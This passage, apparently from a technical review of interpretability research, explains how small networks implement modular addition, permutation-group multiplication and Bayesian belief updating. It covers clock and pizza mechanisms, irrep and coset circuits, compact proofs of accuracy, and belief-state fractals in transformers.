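Weight decay seems to drive the change, since the models did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and some networks improve late but stop short of full accuracy.

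The timing of the weight changes is less clear. In Nanda's model, the weights shrank while the mechanism formed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller network with $p=23$, whose weights kept growing while the test loss fell sharply. Weight decay still removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron in that network.

### The clock and the pizza

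Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design produces a different mechanism. They called Nanda's mechanism the clock and the other one the pizza. Their model that uses the pizza, with $p=59$, has constant attention, meaning it always gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight, so its heads cannot multiply.

The pizza mechanism averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both have midpoints in the direction of 3. The pair 8 + 10 also adds up to 6, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the model only needs to identify the line closest to the midpoint. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the same result for both ends of a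 line, since twice 3 and twice 9 are both 6 modulo 12.

The mechanism fails if the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The formula for the logits shows the same weakness:

$$\text{logit}_{\text{pizza}}(c) \propto \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The clock's formula has only the second factor. The first factor shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle.

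Both models answer every pair correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed internal measurements to tell them apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$. The pizza model uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be the same. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the pizza model, because the difference sets the size of the logit. The third test keeps only the three main circles in the embedding.

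| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, models switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider models switched at a larger share. Many models fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did around 10% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

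Even the pizza model is not purely a pizza. If we keep just one circle, the pizza formula explains 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula 75%. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, fitted the complete logits of such a model and got the opposite result, 86% for the pizza and 98% for the clock. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

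$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are opposite, exactly where the pizza mechanism fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the doubled frequencies but thought they hardly affected the final predictions.

### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues knew that the pizza model's MLP doubles the midpoint's angle because they had tried every input. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so. Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase $\phi$, which is the amount by which its cosine is shifted. If we set aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w_k(a+b)/2+\phi)]$. Its output weight for answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$, with almost exactly twice the phase. The phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates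 an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the familiar method of estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width is given by the size of the neuron's weights. Without the doubled phase, the integral would not produce the cosine of $a+b-c$.

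$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $(x+|x|)/2$, and only the $|x|/2$ part contributes to the result, because the $x/2$ part integrates to zero. He et al. found good evidence for this in their own network. When they replaced its ReLU with $|x|$ or $x^2$ after training, it still answered every pair correctly. With $x$ or $x^3$, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 numbers.

Yip and colleagues also turned the integral into a compact proof about the MLP. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so they could bound the error of each rectangle without running the model on any input. For the four frequencies in their main model, the proved bounds on the relative error were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. As with Max-of-K, the explanation is much more accurate than the proof guarantees. The proof cannot account for rectangles that are too large offsetting nearby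 ones that are too small.

In 100 of 151 training runs, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and output weights. In those 100 models, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem breaks a large modular problem into small ones. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

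The primes 59 and 113 have no smaller factors, so they do not allow this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. At frequency 14 with $p=113$, neighbours on the circle differ by 8, so an approximate coset around the answer $c$ is

$$\{\ldots,\; c-16,\; c-8,\; c,\; c+8,\; c+16,\; \ldots\}$$

A neuron whose input is a cosine is positive on about half of the circle, so it narrows the answer down to about half of the numbers. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it down to different halves, and adding up their outputs singles out the right answer.

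This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, the number required for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p=113$, their formula shows that four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance that the correct answer leads every other answer by 0.4. Clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all followed the logarithmic trend over a wide range of moduli. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks also tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

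The claim is convincing as a description of what the frequencies do together, but it is not true of the individual steps, since a clock's attention heads multiply and a pizza's only average. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare the clock and the pizza to different programs for the same search method. Predicting the effect of patching an attention head would still require knowing whether the model uses a clock or a pizza.

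The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also looser than the name suggests. A remainder modulo 7 leaves 13 possible answers between 0 and 90, so the second remainder is needed. With a prime modulus, each frequency alone identifies the answer, and more frequencies only widen the margin. "Universal" is too strong as well. The main theorem assumes that first-layer neurons respond to single cosines, which held in the networks McCracken and colleagues tested. For later layers, the theorem implies only that neurons combine approximate cosets, which rules out much less.

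### Why training finds single frequencies

None of this explains why training produces cosines. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each one slowly turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error. The first to grow large becomes active, the loss drops, and the active neurons' weights converge. This changes the remaining error, and the process repeats.

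In modular addition, the best direction is a single cosine, because a neuron matches the error better when it specialises in one frequency. The match depends on the product of three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. If a neuron with all its weight in one frequency has a match of 1, a neuron that divides its weight equally between two has a match of $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^3$, or 0.71, because each set shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each frequency.

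The theory also predicts the order in which the network learns frequencies. Kunin and colleagues represented each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern and showed that the network learns the pattern's strongest frequency first. When the pattern was made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order. The usual representation gives each number its own coordinate, which makes all frequencies equally strong, so the theory predicts no order for it.

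He and colleagues explain how one frequency wins in that case. For each frequency in a neuron, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of the input and output waves, and let $D$ be twice the input phase minus the output phase. Early in training,

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\Big(4\beta-\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

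The third equation pulls $D$ towards zero, which produces the doubled phase that numerical integration needs. Under the first two, a wave grows faster the larger it is and the better its phases are aligned. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, with $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\beta$, and one starts 10% larger. When the larger one reaches infinity under these equations, the smaller one has grown only elevenfold. The equations stop being accurate before that point, but they show how a small initial advantage determines which frequency a neuron ends up with.

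Both theories cover only two-layer networks without attention, whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and both assume tiny initial weights and training on every possible pair. Kunin and colleagues also assume that whole groups of neurons become active at once, and they have not proved that their two-step process matches real training on this task. The equations of He and colleagues hold only while the network still assigns roughly equal probability to every answer. Training on every pair leaves no pairs to test on, so neither set of proofs covers grokking.

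The theories also do not explain why transformers use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate coordinate for each number learn nearly all the available frequencies. They do not know why adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

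## Multiplication in non-commutative groups and beyond

Unlike modular addition, many operations can give different results when the order of their inputs changes. The standard example is combining permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Two teams trained the same kind of network to combine permutations, and each described a different algorithm. A third team tried to turn these descriptions into proofs of the networks' accuracy and arrived at a new description that contains parts of both.

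### The permutations of three objects

A group is a set of operations that we can chain together. One of them, the identity $e$, changes nothing, and every operation $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it. The six permutations of three objects form the group $S_3$, which consists of the identity, three swaps, and two cycles that move every object.

Let $xy$ mean "first $x$, then $y$". If $x$ swaps 1 and 2, and $y$ swaps 2 and 3, then $xy$ sends 1 to 3, but $yx$ sends 1 to 2. The order matters, so the group is non-commutative.

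A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices mirrors chaining the operations. For $S_3$, we can put a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if the permutation sends $i$ to $j$, and zeros everywhere else. The matrices for $x$, $y$ and $xy$ are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

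All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into two smaller ones, on the line through that vector and on the plane perpendicular to it. The three coordinate axes project onto the plane as vectors 120 degrees apart, and the permutations act there as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. This two-dimensional representation does not split further, so it is an irreducible representation, or irrep. $S_3$ has two other irreps, each with a single number per permutation. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations, which consist of an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones.

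The character of a representation is the sum of the numbers on each matrix's diagonal:

| Permutation | Sign | Character of the triangle irrep |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 2 |
| Three swaps | −1 | 0 |
| Two cycles | 1 | −1 |

The character is largest at the identity.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The two permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup $H$ of $S_3$. If we follow each with a permutation $x$, we get the coset $Hx$, which contains every permutation that sends 1 to the same place as $x$ does. The six permutations in $S_3$ fall into three such cosets of two permutations each.

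### Matrices or cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained on $S_5$, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Each network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and has to output their product $xy$. It has an embedding for each input, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an unembedding. It has no attention, so it is not a transformer.

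Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply matrices, in an algorithm they call group composition via representations:

1. The embeddings turn $x$ and $y$ into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ of an irrep $\rho$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$.
3. The unembedding scores each candidate answer $z$ by the character $\chi_\rho(xyz^{-1})$.

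If $z$ is the right answer, $xyz^{-1}$ is the identity, and the character is largest at the identity. The rotation mechanism for modular addition is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to an irrep and the character is twice the cosine in the formula for the logits.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the embeddings contained only two of the seven irreps of $S_5$: the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" irrep, the counterpart of the triangle. The characters of these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When they removed the directions in the hidden layer that encode $\rho(xy)$ for the standard irrep, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Removing the directions for $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ made no difference. This intervention shows that the network needs $\rho(xy)$, but it doesn't explain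 how a layer of ReLUs could multiply two matrices. They found similar evidence in transformers trained on seven groups, including $S_5$.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that the input to most neurons takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

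One neuron, for example, checks whether $xy$ sends 1 to 5. If $x$ sends 1 to $k$, the left embedding contributes $6-2k$. If $y$ sends $m$ to 5, the right embedding contributes $2m-6$. The total is $2(m-k)$, which is zero exactly when $xy$ sends 1 to 5. If the neuron is active, $xy$ does not send 1 to 5, and the output weights favour the permutations that don't either. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs detects those cases. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of objects, and together they identify the permutation.

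Stander and colleagues' experiments agreed with the coset account. When they removed every neuron that did not follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. In the parts that remained, reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which does not set negative inputs to zero, lowered the loss.

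Both accounts can fit the same logits because the standard character of $xyz^{-1}$ is the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces logits that look like characters.

The interventions could not settle the dispute either. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the coset algorithm is impossible. Yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before.

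### Sets of vectors that an irrep permutes

The triangle irrep of $S_3$ permutes the triangle's corners, which form a finite set of vectors $B = \{b_1, b_2, b_3\}$. The standard irrep of $S_5$ likewise permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues found that the networks build their neurons from such sets. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair $(b, b')$ of vectors from the set, or several neurons that together act as one. All the neurons in a circuit share a fixed vector $a$. Up to scale, the circuit adds this to the logit of $z$:

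$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,b'\in B} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

Chughtai's team had observed that neurons use the entries of a single irrep, and the term $b^\top\rho(x)\,a$ does this. The term is also constant on cosets, as Stander's team had observed, because it depends only on where $x$ moves $b$ within the set. Wu and colleagues proved that a function on the group has this form exactly when it has both properties. Both earlier teams were right about individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

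To see how they combine, let $c = \rho(x^{-1})b$ and $c' = \rho(y)b'$. Both are members of the set, because the irrep only permutes it. The matrices preserve dot products, so the expression inside the ReLU becomes $a^\top(c-c')$, and the output weight becomes $c^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'$. As $b$ and $b'$ run through the whole set, so do $c$ and $c'$. The sum is therefore

$$f(z\mid x,y) = -\sum_{c,c'\in B} c^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,c'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(c-c')\big]$$

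The three permutations now appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which equals the identity exactly when $z=xy$. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Changing $x$ or $y$ only reassigns the same scores to different answers.

For the right answer, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ is the identity matrix, so the weight is the dot product of $c$ and $c'$. This is largest when $c=c'$, but the ReLU is zero there, so the large products contribute nothing. For a wrong answer, some of the large products occur at pairs where the ReLU is positive, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty.

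We can check this for $S_3$. Give the three vectors length 1, so that any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, and choose $a$ so that its dot products with $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU is then 1 for the pair $(b_1,b_2)$, 2 for $(b_1,b_3)$, 1 for $(b_2,b_3)$, and zero for all other pairs. The right answer scores $0.5\times(1+2+1) = 2$. These are all the scores:

| Effect of $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ on the vectors | Score of $z$ |
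|---|---|
| None (right answer) | 2 |
| Swaps $b_1$ and $b_2$ | 0.5 |
| Swaps $b_2$ and $b_3$ | 0.5 |
| Swaps $b_1$ and $b_3$ | −1 |
| Either cycle | −1 |

The right answer scores 1.5 higher than the next-highest answer. The scores are close to a character but not equal to one, because a character would give all three swaps the same score. This may partly explain why characters did not explain all the variation in the $S_5$ logits. Wu and colleagues proved that for the standard irrep of any permutation group, no wrong answer can score higher than the right one, whatever $a$ is.

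The sign irrep needs only two neurons. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is even and −1 if it is odd. The circuit is

$$f(z\mid x,y) = s(z) - s(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[s(x)-s(y)] - s(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[s(y)-s(x)]$$

where the first term comes from the unembedding's bias.

| $x$ | $y$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Score of even $z$ | Score of odd $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
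| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The circuit always favours answers with the correct sign, but this leaves 60 candidates in $S_5$, so the network also needs a larger irrep.

$S_5$ has two four-dimensional irreps, and the networks in Chughtai's earlier work learned the standard one much more often than the other. The sets of vectors explain this difference. The smallest set that the standard irrep permutes has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the other irrep has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the 128 neurons.

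### What the proofs covered

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, as Gross and colleagues had done for Max-of-K. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the circuit formulas. Because this network is bi-equivariant, the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is the same on every input, so the verifier can compute it with one run instead of 14,400. The verifier then bounds the difference between the real and idealised logits for each input, and counts the inputs where the margin exceeds that bound.

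This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The 0.75 seconds does not include finding the vectors and matching them to neurons, which the team did beforehand.

A verifier based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The account specifies when a neuron's input is zero but leaves the other values and the output weights largely unspecified, so the verifier has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either, because it does not explain the ReLU step. They acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, so these failures do not refute the earlier accounts.

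On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their own account either. In some of these, the vector $a$ varied between neurons. Such networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, perhaps because the network approximates the double sum, much as the pizza network approximates an integral.

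These networks still multiply permutations almost perfectly, and their neurons still have the properties that both earlier teams described. A description can therefore be right about the individual neurons without explaining how they produce the answer. The account did not fit 48% of the networks for $S_4$ and 78% for $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects, so it is far from a general explanation.

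*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the properties of single neurons to be more widespread. It proves that in an idealised version of training, each neuron settles on one irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The neuron's weights for $x$, $y$ and $z$ each correspond to a matrix, and the three matrices become rank-one and align with one another. Wu's team had measured the same pattern. The proof covers every finite group, but it assumes neurons that square their inputs and training on every pair. The paper's explanation of how the neurons work together covers only commutative groups.

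### Long products in transformers

Cosets also appear when transformers multiply many permutations in a row. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to give the running product at every step of a 100-step sequence. The transformers got the first few products right, then typically tracked only partial information about the product. On $S_3$, they tracked whether the product was even or odd. When they got this right, they named the correct permutation 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing among the three permutations with that parity.

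The parities of $x$ and $y$ determine the parity of $xy$. Subgroups whose cosets combine in this way are called normal. The subgroup of permutations that leave object 1 in place is not normal, because knowing where $x$ and $y$ each send object 1 does not determine where $xy$ sends it. But a network that reads one permutation at a time can still track object 1 by updating its position at each step.

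Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers recovered only cosets of normal subgroups. Recurrent networks, which read one step at a time, also passed through cosets of non-normal subgroups during training. In one recurrent network trained on $A_5$, the average internal states for 20 cosets formed an approximate dodecahedron. Swapping that part of the state between two sequences made the network's later predictions follow the other sequence's coset, so the evidence for this network is causal.

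The main evidence about the transformers comes from their output. Shuffling the earlier permutations barely changed their predictions on long sequences, which suggests that they mostly did not use the order. Zhang and Li also modified the training gradients but could not establish why the transformers stop at a partial answer.

### Multiplication without inverses

Representations of a group rely on inverses, but some numbers have no inverse under multiplication modulo a composite number. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. Such a structure is called a monoid, which has an identity and a way to combine elements, but whose elements may lack inverses.

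In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165. They propose that the model sorts the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, there are eight classes. Each forms a group with its own "local" identity and inverses, so group composition via representations can work within each class.

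Modulo 15, the numbers that share only the factor 3 with 15 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their local identity is 6, because multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged. To calculate 4 × 3, the model would first identify this class as the one that contains the answer. It would then multiply the product, 12, by the local inverse of each candidate and check whether the result is 6. Repeated multiplication by 3 gives 3, 9, 12, 6, so the four numbers behave like quarter turns, with 6 as no turn. The character of a turn is twice its cosine:

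| Candidate | Local inverse | 12 × local inverse, modulo 15 | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The trained transformer shows many signs of this algorithm. In the largest class, which has 80 members, 8 of the 79 possible frequencies account for 97% of the variation in the embeddings. One attention head's pattern follows the boundaries between classes, while the other three heads show finer patterns within them. The share of variation in the logits explained by local characters ranges from 71% for the largest class to 99% for a class with only two members, where there is little to explain.

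All of this is correlational, as Chen and colleagues state. They did not ablate or patch anything, and they leave the MLP's multiplication step to future work. The theory also requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × 2 = 0, so the class containing only 2 is not a group.

### An infinite group of reflections

The groups so far are finite, so each element can have its own token. This is impossible for an infinite group, but a network can read each element as a word made from a few basic operations. *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin et al., 2026) tries this with a Coxeter group, a group generated by reflections. $S_3$ is a small example, since two reflections of a triangle generate all six permutations. The paper uses $\widetilde{A}_2$, whose elements are symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles.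 Three reflections, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, generate this group.

Different words can stand for the same symmetry. For example, $a_1a_2a_1$ and $a_2a_1a_2$ are both shortest words for one symmetry. The team trained a one-layer transformer to predict which letters can begin a shortest word for a given symmetry, and also studied the same task for last letters. In this example, the correct answer to both tasks is $a_1$ and $a_2$. Accuracy on first letters was nearly 100% when every symmetry was written in a standard form, the alphabetically first of its shortest words. With random words, accuracy began to fall at length 5.

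The attention patterns led Grigsby and colleagues to two mathematical results. On the first-letter task, the final token attended mostly to the beginning of the word, and they then proved that the first six letters of the standard form always determine the answer. On the last-letter task, the final token attended to every other position, which led to a rule for any shortest word $s_1s_2\ldots s_n$. Its last letter always belongs to the answer, and its second-to-last letter belongs exactly when $s_i=s_{i+2}$ for some $i$ with the same parity as $n$. By this rule, $a_3a_1a_2a_1$ can end in $a_1$ or $a_2$, but $a_1a_2a_1a_3$ can end only in $a_3$.

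Experts may already know both results, though the team found no explicit statement of them. The team also hid all but the first five letters from the model, and the model's accuracy on first letters remained high. This shows that the model gets most of its information about the first letter from those five letters, but not what it computes from them. A finite procedure for finding the possible first and last letters already existed, but nobody has yet checked whether the transformer's weights implement it.

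## Belief states as points in a simplex

In modular addition and group multiplication, every input has one right answer, and researchers worked out the algorithms by reverse-engineering trained networks. In text, many different words could come next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) start from the training data instead of the weights. If we know the random process that generated the data, we can calculate what an ideal predictor has to keep track of, which gives us a definite shape to look for inside the network.

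### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. Its states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after what comes next. Each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$:

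$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0.5&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0.5&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A belief state $\eta$ is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens seen so far. We write it as a row vector. Before the next token arrives, the probability that the process will emit $x$ and end up in state $j$ is $\sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$, which is entry $j$ of $\eta T^{(x)}$. Adding up the entries gives the total probability of $x$, written $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Bayes' rule tells us to divide by this total:

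$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Suppose an observer starts with $\eta = (\frac13, \frac13, \frac13)$ and sees a 1. Then $\eta T^{(1)} = (\frac16, 0, \frac13)$, the entries add up to $\frac12$, and the new belief is $(\frac13, 0, \frac23)$. If the next token is a 0, then $\eta T^{(0)} = (\frac13, \frac13, 0)$, the total is $\frac23$, and the belief becomes $(\frac12, \frac12, 0)$. Another 1 would settle the matter:

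| Tokens seen | Belief ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The next token is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "1, 0, 1", but the predictions for the token after that are very different. A belief state therefore contains more than the next-token prediction.

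The possible beliefs over a set of states form a simplex. With three states, this is a triangle whose corners stand for certainty and whose centre stands for equal probabilities. An observer of the Zero-One-Random process can reach only seven points in its triangle. The reachable beliefs and the updates between them are called the mixed-state presentation, which is itself an HMM whose hidden states are beliefs.

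### The Mess3 fractal

The Mess3 process has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

If the belief starts at equal probabilities, an A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would then make it about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B would make it (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each token's update maps the whole triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it. After one token the belief lies in one of three smaller triangles, after two in one of nine still smaller ones, and so on, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

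Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They fed it every possible input and recorded the final residual-stream vector $a$, which has 64 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ that make $Wa + c$ as close as possible to the correct belief for each input. The beliefs lie in a plane, so the regression finds the two-dimensional projection of the vectors that best matches them. The projected points formed the predicted fractal.

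A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran several controls. At earlier checkpoints, the fractal was blurry or missing, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the regression cannot produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

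These controls do not rule out the simpler explanation that the network represents only its next-token prediction. In Mess3, every belief gives a different next-token prediction, so such a network would show much the same shape.

### Beliefs that predict the same next token

The Random-Random-XOR process distinguishes between the two explanations. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the cycle starts and has just seen its first bit should predict 0 and 1 with equal probability, whatever that bit was. But the observer has to remember the bit to predict the XOR. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction.

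Shai and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of belief states in the trained network's representation. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched those between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore preserves distinctions that aren't necessary for predicting the next token.

The regression failed on every layer taken alone, including the final one, and worked only on the concatenated vectors from all layers. The final vector at each position is used only to predict the next token, so the network can drop all other information by then. That information can survive in earlier layers, where attention heads at later positions read it. The theory does not predict how the information should be divided among the layers.

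The theory also does not require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Experiments showed that trained transformers do represent them linearly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, by Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), reports the same geometry in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

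### How attention could update beliefs

The update rule processes tokens in order, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. An attention head has no such intermediate results and can only add up contributions from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the best a head could do under this restriction and compared it with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

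Let $\pi$ be the starting belief, let $b(z)$ be the belief after seeing only the token $z$, and let $T$ be the sum of the token matrices, which moves a belief one step forward without any new evidence. The constrained belief at position $d$ is

$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(b(z_s)\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\big)$$

Every token adds its own correction, as if it were the only token anyone had seen, and older corrections have faded more. For Mess3 we can calculate how fast they fade. Let $q$ be the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and let $v$ be a correction, whose three entries add up to zero. One step changes the first entry to

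$$(1-2q)v_1 + q(v_2+v_3) = (1-2q)v_1 - qv_1 = (1-3q)v_1$$

and does the same to the others. A token $n$ places back should therefore count for $(1-3q)^n$ as much as the current one.

The trained heads matched this closely. Their attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell by a factor of about $1-3q$ with each step back. Their value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, which pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the residual stream contained the fractal of the constrained beliefs instead of the true ones.

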